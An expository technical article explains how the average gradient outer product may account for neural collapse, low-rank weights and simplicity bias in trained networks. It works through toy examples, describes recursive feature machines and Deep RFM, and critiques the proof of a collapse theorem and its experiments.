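# Gradient outer product explanations of neural collapse, low-rank weights and simplicity bias

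## What is to be explained, and what the average gradient outer product is

Neural collapse, low-rank weights and simplicity bias are three regularities that appear in trained neural networks, although nobody designs them in. A neural network classifier passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers and returns a score for each class. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of labelled examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

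An example's feature vector at a layer is the list of numbers it produces there. After long training, the feature vectors of examples in the same class are often nearly identical (neural collapse). The weight matrices respond to only a few directions of their input (low-rank bias). When several patterns in the input predict the label equally well, the network tends to use the simplest (simplicity bias).

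Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues trace neural collapse, low-rank weights and simplicity bias to a single operation. In their account (*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, 2022), each layer stretches its input along the directions that change the prediction most and shrinks the others. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix that ranks directions by how much they change the prediction. The competing account starts from the size of the weights and the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find.

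### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) first reported neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 models, using three standard image-classification architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training after the networks stopped making errors on the training images, and measured the feature vectors at the last layer before the classifier.

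Measuring collapse takes two covariance matrices. A covariance matrix describes how a cloud of vectors spreads around its mean, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the average squared distance from that mean. The within-class covariance describes the spread of examples around the mean of their own class. The between-class covariance describes the spread of the class means around the global mean. Dividing one trace by the other gives the NC1 ratio:

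$$\text{NC1 ratio} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)}.$$

Suppose features are single numbers, with one class at 1 and 3 and another at −1 and −3. The class means are 2 and −2, the within-class variance is 1, and the between-class variance is 4, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.25. Full within-class collapse, NC1, means a ratio of zero. Multiplying every feature by ten does not change the ratio. When features are vectors, shrinking only the directions in which members of a class differ lowers it, and much of the dispute is about what causes that shrinking.

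The other property that matters here, NC2, concerns the arrangement of the class means. Papyan and colleagues found that the means, after subtraction of the global mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. That fixes the angle. Take $K$ centred class means, scale them to length one, and call the inner product between any two of them $c$. Centred means of equally large classes sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum, $K + K(K-1)c$, is zero too, and therefore

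$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Under neural collapse, the centred class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which the angle between any two means is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 degrees for three and about 96 degrees for ten. Some papers also count class means that are perpendicular to each other before centring. If those means have equal length, centring turns them into the same frame, so the two versions differ less than they seem to.

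Papyan and colleagues listed two more properties of the last layer: the classifier's weights line up with the class means, and its decision reduces to picking the nearest class mean. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) recount in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* that He and Su (2022) and Rangamani and colleagues (2023) later measured collapse in intermediate layers, where it increases with depth. Collapse before the last layer is called deep neural collapse.

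All of this describes training examples. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve while collapse progressed, and suggested that the geometry helps networks generalize. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes the link. A ResNet18 trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images, and in several settings more collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. An explanation of collapse therefore explains how a network arranges the data it has fitted, but may not explain why it predicts well on new data.

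### Low-rank weights

Any matrix $W$ has a singular value decomposition, $W = USV^\top$. When $W$ acts on an input, $V^\top$ first expresses the input along a set of perpendicular directions, the right singular vectors. $S$ then scales each component by its own factor, the singular value, and $U$ rotates the result. The rank of $W$ is the number of nonzero singular values. Trained weights almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so in practice "low rank" means that few singular values are large enough to matter. A layer with 512 inputs, ten large singular values and 502 tiny but nonzero ones has full rank, yet differences between inputs along the 502 corresponding directions barely affect its output.

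Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, cite a body of work finding that deep nonlinear networks trained by gradient methods often end up with low-rank weight matrices. Engineers already use this to fine-tune language models quickly.

The factor $U$ drops out of one useful product:

$$W^\top W = V S^2 V^\top.$$

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues named $W^\top W$ the neural feature matrix. In the singular value decomposition $W = USV^\top$, $U$ only rotates and so changes no distances. $W^\top W$ alone therefore determines how far apart two inputs are after multiplication by $W$. Its eigenvectors are the input directions that the layer stretches independently, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the stretching factors. $S$ and $V$ together determine $W^\top W$ and are called the right singular structure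 of the layer.

### Simplicity bias

The third regularity, simplicity bias, is harder to put into a formula. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe it as networks' tendency to use the "simplest" (their quotation marks) available features even when several indicate the class equally well. In the standard demonstration, each picture pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which is enough to determine the label, and the network relies on the digit.

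A common consequence is that networks rely on spurious features, which are input patterns that correlate with the label without causing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier studies of networks that recognize adhesive bandages by the fingers they are wrapped around, and of networks that predict skin cancer from the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink is easier to detect than the cancer, and the two occur together in the training data.

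### The average gradient outer product

Take a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction. Its gradient at a point, $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of its slopes there: how fast the output changes when one input coordinate changes slightly and the others stay put. Multiplying the gradient, as a column, by its own transpose gives a square matrix, the outer product, in which the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the product of slope $j$ and slope $k$. The AGOP is the average of these matrices over the $n$ training points:

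$$\text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

If the model has several outputs, as a classifier does, each output contributes its own term and the terms add up.

A case with two inputs can be done by hand. Let $f = x_1^2 + 0.1\,x_2$, with three data points at which $x_1$ equals 1, −1 and 2. The slope along $x_1$ is $2x_1$ and the slope along $x_2$ is always 0.1, so the gradients are (2, 0.1), (−2, 0.1) and (4, 0.1). The top-left entry of the AGOP is the average of 4, 4 and 16. The off-diagonal entries average 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. Altogether

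$$\text{AGOP} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0.133 \\ 0.133 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP}^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.83 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The square root of a matrix here is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the original when multiplied by itself. Multiplying the data by this square root scales $x_1$ by about 2.83 and $x_2$ by about 0.09, with a slight mixing of the two. Unit steps in the two coordinates covered the same distance before the multiplication, but afterwards a unit step in $x_1$ covers a distance of 2.83 and one in $x_2$ covers 0.1.

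An identity in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives those distances an exact meaning: for any direction $z$, $z^\top \text{AGOP}\, z$ equals the squared slope of $f$ along $z$, averaged over the data. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is the direction in which a small change to the inputs changes the output most, on average. In the example it lies within one degree of the $x_1$ axis. A function that varies only along a few directions has an AGOP of correspondingly low rank, which is why the AGOP is relevant to low-rank weights.

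Papers in this literature use "projection onto the AGOP" loosely, to mean multiplication by its square root. This multiplication reweights directions, stretching influential ones and shrinking weak ones, and it nearly removes a direction only when the prediction hardly depends on it. A strict projection would remove some directions entirely and leave the rest unchanged.

The AGOP squares the slopes, so their signs are lost. In the worked example, the points with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$ receive the same prediction if they share the same $x_2$, but the reweighting increases the distance between them from 2 to about 5.7. This happens because the AGOP measures how sensitive the prediction is along a direction, not whether the predictions at two points are equal. The result also depends on where the data lie. If all three points had been at $x_1 = 0$, the slope along $x_1$ would have been zero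 at each of them, and the AGOP would have ranked $x_2$ first.

The matrix predates its use in deep learning. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to statistical work by Härdle and Stoker (1989) and Hristache and colleagues (2001). *xRFM* (2025), which applies it to tabular data, compares the procedure to a supervised form of principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, while the AGOP finds those in which the prediction varies most.

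### The neural feature ansatz

So far the AGOP is something one can compute for any differentiable predictor. The neural feature ansatz (NFA) connects it to the weights of a network. An ansatz is an educated guess that one adopts and then tests, and this one is that, in a trained network, the neural feature matrix of every layer is proportional to a power of the AGOP:

$$W^\top W \propto (\text{AGOP})^{s}, \qquad s > 0,$$

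where the gradients run with respect to the input of that particular layer and no longer with respect to the original data.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers whose first-layer weights started near zero. After subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones, they compared the two matrices entry by entry and found a median correlation above 0.85. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, adapted the ansatz to networks that process images patch by patch. They found correlations above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13 models pretrained on ImageNet.

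Proportionality would mean a correlation of exactly one. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) point out in *Feature learning as alignment* that real networks fall short of that by an amount that depends on the architecture and the training. Even a high correlation can hide differences in the small entries, because the largest entries dominate it. For example, the AGOP from the worked example and a matrix with 8 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere have a cosine similarity, the measure most of the later papers use, of 0.9997, although the AGOP keeps a little of $x_2$ and the other matrix erases it. This matters for explaining collapse and low rank, where the question is how strongly a layer suppresses its weak directions.

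The exponent $s$ differs between papers. The 2022 statement uses $s = 1$, so $W^\top W$ is proportional to the AGOP and a layer multiplies its input by the square root of the AGOP, up to a rotation and an overall scale. Later papers commonly compare $W^\top W$ with the square root of the AGOP, $s = 1/2$, in which case the layer applies a fourth root. The eigenvectors are the same either way, but the strength of the reweighting differs. In the two-variable example, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest stretch is about 32 to 1 with $s = 1$ and under 6 to 1 with $s = 1/2$.

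Linear networks show where the exponent comes from. If a network has $L$ layers with the same single weight $w$ in each, then $f(x) = w^L x$ and the gradient is $w^L$. The AGOP is therefore $w^{2L}$, and $W^\top W$ is $w^2$, which is the AGOP to the power $1/L$. The square root is the two-layer case. Tansley and colleagues prove the same relation for the first layer of deep linear networks with full matrices, provided that neighbouring layers start out balanced ($W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$) and that the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) consider it a drawback of the ansatz that the exponent has to be tuned to the network's depth.

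### The recursive feature machine

Since the AGOP needs only a predictor with gradients, one can use it to learn features without a neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did so with kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a new point's label from its similarity to every training point. The similarity function is called the kernel. One common choice, the Laplace kernel, decays exponentially with distance. Fitting the model means solving a linear system for a weight on each training point. An ordinary kernel does not depend on the labels, so the method does not learn which input features matter.

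The recursive feature machine (RFM) supplies the missing part by replacing ordinary distance with a weighted one, $\|x - z\|_M = \sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}$, where the matrix $M$ starts as the identity, which gives every coordinate equal weight. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Fit a kernel regression to the training data with the current $M$.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor at the training points.
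3. Make the AGOP, or a power of it, the new $M$, which amounts to reweighting the inputs, and go back to the fit.

Suppose the first fit recovers the function of the worked example and the kernel is $\exp(-\|x-z\|_M)$. At the start, two points one unit apart along any coordinate have a similarity of 0.37. After one round with $M$ equal to the AGOP, the similarity is 0.90 for two points that differ by one unit in $x_2$ and 0.06 for two that differ by one unit in $x_1$. The next fit will treat the points in the first pair as near-duplicates. The power of the AGOP used in the update also varies between papers. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), the common choice is now $s = 1/2$, while the loop of 2022 used the AGOP itself.

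On the 121 tabular datasets, the RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, modestly above the 83.8% of the same Laplace kernel without the loop. The neural networks in the comparison averaged 79.4%. The RFM is useful for the present question because it reweights by the AGOP explicitly and does not train layers of weights by gradient descent. Deep RFM, a layered version, also passes the data through an untrained random feature map after each reweighting. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues used it to study collapse.

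### The two positions

On the first position, the AGOP is the mechanism behind all three phenomena, and a layer of a trained network does roughly what a round of the RFM does. The reweighting shrinks the differences among examples of one class because those differences hardly affect the prediction, so the examples draw together. Weight matrices end up with few large singular values because few directions affect the prediction. A simple or spurious pattern comes to dominate the prediction because the output is most sensitive to it, and the reweighting amplifies whatever the output is sensitive to. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the general case and applied it to simplicity bias, and Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues extended it to deep neural collapse.

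The other position rests on two ideas about training. Weight decay adds an explicit penalty to the loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2$, which is half a small constant times the sum of the squared weights, so each step pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others without any penalty. For example, infinitely many pairs of weights sum to 2, but gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

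On this view, such preferences produce the three regularities by selecting among the many networks that fit the data. Low rank and collapse arise because they let a network fit the labels with small weights, and simplicity bias reflects the kind of function that gradient descent tends to find. The usual argument for collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer feature vectors as free variables and ignores the input data. The agreement between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP must then be derived too, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues try to derive it from the conditions that weights must satisfy once training with weight decay has converged. The two positions do not belong to entirely separate research groups, since Mikhail Belkin is an author of both their paper and the 2022 paper that proposed the ansatz.

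## How repeated projection collapses classes in Deep RFM

In an ordinary network, gradient descent changes every weight matrix at once, and one can compare the result with the AGOP only afterwards. In Deep RFM, the reweighting is an explicit step followed by an untrained random map, so one can measure separately how much each contributes to class collapse. Beaglehole and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) reported that the reweighting makes classes collapse layer by layer. Their paper is the strongest case for the AGOP as a cause of neural collapse.

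In their 2023 paper on convolutional networks, Beaglehole and colleagues stacked recursive feature machines to improve kernel methods on images, not to study collapse. The single-layer version learned edge detectors, as the first layers of convolutional networks do, and the stacked version predicted more accurately than fixed kernels. The 2024 experiments simplify the method by using one round of AGOP per layer instead of several, and otherwise change little.

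### The algorithm

Put the training examples side by side as the columns of a matrix $X_l$, where $l$ is the layer. The matrix $Y$ holds the labels in the same order. Each of its columns has a 1 in the row of the example's class and 0 elsewhere. One layer of Deep RFM then consists of five steps:

1. Divide each column of $X_l$ by its length, so that every example has length one.
2. Solve for the coefficients of a kernel predictor, $\alpha_l = Y\,(k_l(X_l, X_l) + \gamma I)^{-1}$. Here $k_l(X_l, X_l)$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and $\gamma$ is an optional penalty on large coefficients. With $\gamma = 0$ the predictor reproduces every training label exactly, or "interpolates" the labels.
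3. Form the predictor $f_l(x) = \alpha_l\, k_l(X_l, x)$.
4. Compute its AGOP at the training examples, $M_l = \sum_i \nabla f_l(x_i)\, \nabla f_l(x_i)^\top$. The algorithm sums where the definition averages, which changes only the overall scale.
5. Set $X_{l+1} = \Phi_l(M_l^{1/2} X_l)$, where $\Phi_l$ is the random feature map.

After the last layer, one more kernel predictor, fitted to the final features, gives the output. The random map has the form $\Phi_l(x) = \sigma(W_l x + b_l)$. The entries of $W_l$ are random and fixed, $b_l$ is an optional random offset, and $\sigma$ is either the cosine or the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The labels enter only through the fit in step 2, so the random map itself doesn't use any information about which inputs share a class.

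If Deep RFM is viewed as a neural network, layer $l$ has weight matrix $W_l M_l^{1/2}$ and neural feature matrix $M_l^{1/2} W_l^\top W_l M_l^{1/2}$. When $W_l$ has many more rows than columns and suitably scaled entries, $W_l^\top W_l$ is close to the identity, so the neural feature matrix is close to $M_l$. Deep RFM therefore satisfies the neural feature ansatz with exponent $s = 1$ almost by construction. Its behaviour shows what follows if the ansatz holds nearly exactly, but how far this carries over to networks trained by gradient descent has to be tested separately.

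### One projection with a linear predictor

The argument for collapse is shortest when the predictor is linear, $f(x) = \beta^\top x$, with one column of $\beta$ per class. The slope of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the AGOP is $\beta\beta^\top$. Suppose also that the predictor interpolates, so that $\beta^\top x = y$ for every training example $x$ with label vector $y$. Then

$$\beta\beta^\top x = \beta y.$$

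The right-hand side depends on $x$ only through its label, so multiplying by the AGOP maps every example of a class to the same point.

Deep RFM multiplies by the square root of the AGOP instead, and the outcome is even tidier. The inner product between two transformed examples is

$$x_i^\top M x_j = (\beta^\top x_i)^\top(\beta^\top x_j) = y_i^\top y_j,$$

which is 1 for classmates and 0 for examples of different classes. Vectors of length one whose inner product is one are identical, so within-class collapse (NC1) is complete. The class means are perpendicular and equally long, which gives NC2 as well.

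If a linear function gives two examples the same prediction, it is constant along the direction that joins them, so the AGOP gives that direction no weight. This need not hold for a nonlinear function. The earlier example $f = x_1^2 + 0.1x_2$ gave equal predictions to points at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, but the reweighting pushed them apart.

Interpolation also matters, and a linear function can interpolate arbitrary labels only if the examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image and tens of thousands of images, so its raw pixels don't meet this condition. When the examples are independent, a linear function can interpolate any labels, including random ones, and the projection would collapse randomly labelled classes just as completely. Collapse in this setting is therefore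 evidence that the predictor fits the training labels, but not that it has learned anything that holds for new data.

This small example uses a predictor that is only nearly linear. The data are four unit vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in class 1 and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in class 2. All pairs are perpendicular except $x_1$ and $x_3$, whose inner product is 0.5, so $x_1$ is more similar to a member of the other class than to $x_2$, which is in its own class. Let $G = X^\top X$ be the Gram matrix of inner products. The predictor uses the kernel matrix $G + 0.1I$, which is the linear kernel with 0.1 added to each example's similarity to itself.

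The bonus weakens the fit. The predictor can reproduce part of each label by memorizing the example through its self-similarity, and only the remaining part comes from a linear function with a slope that the AGOP can pick up. After one projection the features are, up to a rotation, the columns of $Y G (G + 0.1I)^{-1}$:

| Example | Class | Feature vector after one projection |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | (0.885, 0.052) |
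| $x_2$ | 1 | (0.909, 0) |
| $x_3$ | 2 | (0.052, 0.885) |
| $x_4$ | 2 | (0, 0.909) |

Before the projection, the trace of the within-class covariance is 0.5 and that of the between-class covariance is 0.1875, so the NC1 ratio is 2.67. Afterwards, the traces are 0.00082 and 0.380, and the ratio is 0.0022. Without the bonus, the features would be exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the ratio would be zero. With a bonus of 1, which equals each vector's squared length, one projection still reduces the ratio to 0.054. In this example, collapse does not require a nearly linear predictor, although it is faster with one.

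### What the random map does to the classes

Between two projections the data pass through the random map, and Beaglehole and colleagues argue that this step can only do harm to NC1. They rely on a formula from Cho and Saul (2009). If $x$ and $z$ have length one and meet at an angle $\theta$, and the random matrix has independent Gaussian entries with variance $2/D$, where $D$ is the number of rows, then the expected inner product after the ReLU map is

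$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\right).$$

Individual draws stay close to this value when the map is wide.

The formula implies that ReLU features are never farther apart than the vectors they came from, because its value is never smaller than $\cos\theta$, the inner product before the map. The squared distance shrinks by about 4% for two vectors 10 degrees apart and by about 32% for two perpendicular ones. The appendix of the 2024 paper draws the opposite conclusion from the formula, that distances between examples generally grow, and grow relatively more for nearby examples.

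The conclusion about NC1 still holds in the typical case. When points in the same class are closer together than points in different classes, the map shrinks the gaps between classes by a larger fraction than the gaps within them, so the NC1 ratio rises. In the four-vector example, an infinitely wide ReLU map leaves the within-class trace nearly unchanged at 0.00081 and reduces the between-class trace from 0.380 to 0.263. The ratio rises from 0.0022 to 0.0031, so the map undoes only a small part of the collapse produced by the projection.

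The cosine map pushes distinct nearby examples apart, by a larger factor the closer they are. Its random features approximate a kernel that decays exponentially with distance. Two examples one bandwidth apart (the distance over which similarity falls to 37%) end up at an angle of about 68 degrees. The main text's description, a rapidly decaying function applied to the similarity between examples, is accurate for a kernel like this.

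Although the nonlinear map worsens collapse, Deep RFM needs it because it gives the data new dimensions, which the next predictor uses to separate what the previous one could not. With a linear map instead, the features of a $K$-class problem would span at most $K$ dimensions after one projection, and a further linear fit could only recombine those dimensions. In the four-vector example, a second projection after a linear map gives an NC1 ratio of 0.0021, hardly better than the 0.0022 after the first, and later projections cannot take it to zero.

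### Collapse over many layers

Beaglehole and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem by means of a standard approximation. Take many high-dimensional examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A smooth kernel is then almost linear in the inner product between two different examples, while the similarity of an example to itself is larger than the linear trend would predict. After subtraction of a constant and rescaling, the similarity table is approximately

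$$k(X) \approx X^\top X + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ measures the excess. The predictor's kernel has excess $\hat\lambda$, and the random map's kernel has excess $\lambda_{\text{map}}$. The four-vector example used this form with $\hat\lambda = 0.1$.

The two constants have opposite effects. A large $\hat\lambda$ lets the predictor memorize examples one at a time, which moves it away from the linear case. A large $\lambda_{\text{map}}$ helps because adding $\lambda_{\text{map}} I$ to the Gram matrix amounts to giving each example its own direction, which lets a linear function fit any labels.

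The theorem (5.3 in their numbering) assumes that the data have at least as many dimensions as there are examples and that the Gram matrix of the original data has full rank, so that no example is a combination of the others. If one asks for collapse only from some later layer onward, it is enough that the map feeding that layer has more features than there are examples. There is no penalty on the coefficients ($\gamma = 0$). The analysis also replaces the normalization of each example with a single rescaling of all of them by a constant $\kappa^{-1}$. Let $n$ be the number of examples per class. If, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

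$$\hat\lambda \le \frac{C\,\lambda_{\text{map}}}{2\,(1 + \lambda_{\text{map}}^{-1})\, n}\,(1 - \epsilon),$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, then the data approach full collapse from layer to layer. To measure this, let $\tilde G_l$ be the Gram matrix of the features right after a projection. The entries of $Y^\top Y$ are 1 for classmates and 0 for everyone else, so it is the Gram matrix of fully collapsed data. Call the size of the difference between the two $E_l$. For every layer from the second on,

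$$E_{l+1} \le (1-\epsilon)\,E_l + O\!\left(\left(\hat\lambda / \lambda_{\text{map}}\right)^2\right), \qquad E_l = \|\tilde G_l - Y^\top Y\|.$$ The distance from collapse falls by at least the fraction $\epsilon$ per layer, down to a small leftover error. Geometric decay of this kind also matches what He and Su (2022) measured across the layers of trained networks.

Any full-rank data end up near $Y^\top Y$, so the images affect only how the process starts. This fits a little awkwardly with the paper's motivation, since the paper criticizes the unconstrained features model for discarding the training data. The paper's own setting includes the data and a learned predictor, but it leads to the same collapsed geometry.

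The condition on $\hat\lambda$ is strict as printed. With $\lambda_{\text{map}} = 1$, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1/2$, so that the distance halves at each layer, $\hat\lambda$ can be at most $1/(8n)$. That is 0.0625 for two examples per class, 0.00125 for a hundred, and 0.000025 for 5,000, as in a ten-class dataset with 50,000 images. Almost no kernel used in practice is that close to linear.

Most of this severity comes from an algebraic slip in the proof. Let $A^* = Y^\top Y + \lambda_{\text{map}} I$ be the Gram matrix that collapsed data would have after the random map. A lemma in the paper (C.2) gives the inverse of $A^*$ correctly, and multiplying it out yields

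$$Y^\top Y (A^*)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n + \lambda_{\text{map}}}\, Y^\top Y.$$

The proof instead continues with the factor $1 + \lambda_{\text{map}}^{-1}$. For $n = 5000$ and $\lambda_{\text{map}} = 1$, this factor is 2, but the correct one is 1/5001.

The conclusion survives the correction and becomes stronger. If $A$ is the Gram matrix that enters a layer, the Gram matrix after the projection is exactly $P\,Y^\top Y P$ with $P = A(A + \hat\lambda I)^{-1}$. At $A = A^*$ the matrix $P$ merely rescales $Y^\top Y$, so collapsed data stay collapsed. Now let $A$ differ from $A^*$ by an error of size $e$. Subtracting the two versions of $P$ and bounding the difference shows that, with balanced classes and the matching choice of $\kappa$, the error after the next projection is at most

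$$(2r + r^2)\, e, \qquad r = \frac{\hat\lambda}{\hat\lambda + \lambda_{\text{map}}}.$$

The number of examples cancels because the size of $Y^\top Y$, $n$, is divided by $n + \lambda_{\text{map}}$. The error shrinks at every layer as long as $\hat\lambda$ is below about $0.7\,\lambda_{\text{map}}$. With $\hat\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda_{\text{map}} = 1$, it falls at least fivefold per layer, whether there are two examples per class or five thousand. The matching rescaling constant is $\kappa = \left(\frac{n + \lambda_{\text{map}}}{n + \lambda_{\text{map}} + \hat\lambda}\right)^2$. The printed $\kappa$ would scale the features slightly differently, which doesn't affect the NC1 ratio.

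So the theorem is sound in substance, given its model of the kernels. The model is harder to defend. Two examples that a projection has made identical must receive identical features from any fixed map, but the formula $\tilde X^\top \tilde X + \lambda_{\text{map}} I$ places them a squared distance of $2\lambda_{\text{map}}$ apart. The approximation therefore breaks down just as collapse sets in. The four-vector example shows how much this matters. The table follows the NC1 ratio through two projections, with $\hat\lambda = 0.1$ and no rescaling in between:

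| Stage | Linear map | Very wide ReLU map | Idealized map, $\lambda_{\text{map}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| After the first projection | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| After the map | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.80 |
| After the second projection | 0.0021 | 0.0013 | 0.000006 |

The idealized map scatters points of the same class far more than a real ReLU map does, but it also gives each point its own direction, which lets the second projection collapse the class almost perfectly. With a real ReLU map, the second projection still improves on the first in this tiny example, but by a factor of less than two, compared with several hundred for the idealized map. I trust the theorem's prediction that repeated projection increases collapse, but I trust its predicted speed much less.

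A rough estimate for the kernels in the experiments leads to the same conclusion. For unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular, expanding the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\|x - z\|/2)$ and dividing by its slope gives $\hat\lambda \approx 1.9$. The same expansion of the ReLU formula gives $\lambda_{\text{map}} \approx 0.36$. Their ratio is about 5, well above the 0.7 that even the corrected condition allows, so the experiments test something the theorem leaves unproved. This does not mean that collapse will fail, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The estimate is also limited because real images are far from perpendicular.

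### Collapse as the best choice of kernel

The second theoretical argument (Theorem 5.4) drops the linear approximation and looks at what an ideal kernel would be. Ordinary kernel regression fixes the similarity function and looks for good coefficients. Beaglehole and colleagues let the similarity function vary as well. Their kernels have the form $k_M(x, z) = \phi(\|x - z\|_M)$, where $\phi$ decreases with distance, equals 1 at distance zero and never reaches zero. The problem is to choose the predictor $f$ and the matrix $M$ together so as to minimize

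$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(X) - Y\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}_M}^2.$$

The last term penalizes the norm of $f$, which is large when the predictor needs large coefficients to fit the data.

They then relax the problem by searching over all similarity tables $k$ that have ones on the diagonal, no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues, whether or not some $M$ produces them. They prove that the unique best table is $k^* = Y^\top Y$, the neural-collapse pattern in which examples in the same class have similarity 1 and examples in different classes have similarity 0.

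The published proof treats all classes together through the eigenvalues of $k$. Arguing one class at a time is shorter and reaches the same optimum. For a fixed table $k$, the best coefficients have a closed form, and the cost that remains is

$$\mu \sum_c y_c^\top (k + \mu I)^{-1} y_c,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $y_c$ has a 1 for each member of class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The function $1/(\lambda + \mu)$ is convex in the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so Jensen's inequality bounds the cost of class $c$ from below by $n\mu/(a + \mu)$, where $a$ is $n$ times the average similarity among members of the class, each one's similarity to itself included. No similarity can exceed 1, so $a$ is at most $n$, and the bound is lowest when all classmates are perfectly similar. The cost equals that lowest value only if, in addition, $y_c$ is an eigenvector of $k$, which forces the similarity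 to every other class to zero.

When examples in a class are identical under the kernel, their coefficients add together to produce the shared label, so each coefficient can be small. With the four examples above and $\mu = 0.1$, the regularized loss is 0.36 for a table that treats all examples as unrelated and 0.19 for the collapsed table. The gap widens with class size, since the collapsed table's loss per example is $\mu/(n + \mu)$. The result depends entirely on the norm penalty, which connects it to the rival explanation of collapse.

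The theorem's implications for the original problem, with its matrix $M$, depend on how well the relaxed problem matches it. When the examples are linearly independent, some choice of $M$ puts examples of the same class at distance zero and different classes arbitrarily far apart. Since $\phi$ is never exactly zero, the similarity between classes only approaches zero as $M$ grows without bound, so no $M$ attains the optimum. Under the kernel $\exp(-\|x - z\|_M)$, for example, a similarity of 0.01 requires a distance of 4.6, and a similarity of 0.000001 requires 13.8. When the examples outnumber their dimensions, as they do in MNIST, the relaxed and original problems can have different solutions.

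Beaglehole and colleagues describe the connection between the recursive feature machine and this objective as informal. The loop fits the best coefficients for its current $M$. They argue that setting $M$ to the AGOP should also lower the objective, because it removes variation along directions irrelevant to the task, but they do not prove that a round of the loop lowers it. They correctly add that a dot-product kernel combined with the AGOP of an interpolating linear classifier gives $k^*$ exactly, but the theorem covers only distance-based kernels. With $\exp(-\|x - z\|_M)$ and the same AGOP, examples from the same class reach a similarity of 1, while examples from different classes stay at a distance of $\sqrt 2$ and have a similarity of 0.24. A larger multiple of the AGOP would bring that similarity nearer to zero, so the AGOP gives the right directions for the optimum, but the argument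 does not determine the scale.

### The experiments

The theory covers idealized kernels and infinite limits, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Beaglehole and colleagues ran Deep RFM on the first 50,000 images of each of three datasets with ten classes: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The predictor at each layer interpolated the labels with a Laplace kernel of bandwidth 2, except that the runs on MNIST with a ReLU map used a Gaussian kernel. The ReLU map had 1,024 features and the cosine map had 4,096. The labels were +1 for the correct class and −1 for the others, whereas the theory uses 1 and 0. This changes the angles between the class vectors before centring, but after centring only their scale differs.

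The collapse is clearest in the inner products between all pairs of training images, computed after subtracting the global mean and rescaling to length one. In the first layer, these show only faint class structure. After 18 layers, they approximately match those of fully collapsed data. They are near 1 for images of the same class and near −1/9 for images of different classes, which is the value for ten class means in a simplex equiangular tight frame. The classes in SVHN also collapse, even though it contains many more images of some digits than of others.

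To find out which part of a layer reduces the NC1 ratio, they computed it at three points in every layer: on the incoming data, after multiplication by $M_l^{1/2}$, and after the random map. On all three datasets and with both maps, multiplication by $M_l^{1/2}$ accounted for the whole reduction, while the random map increased the ratio. The ratio fell roughly exponentially with depth, as the theorem predicts for its idealized kernels.

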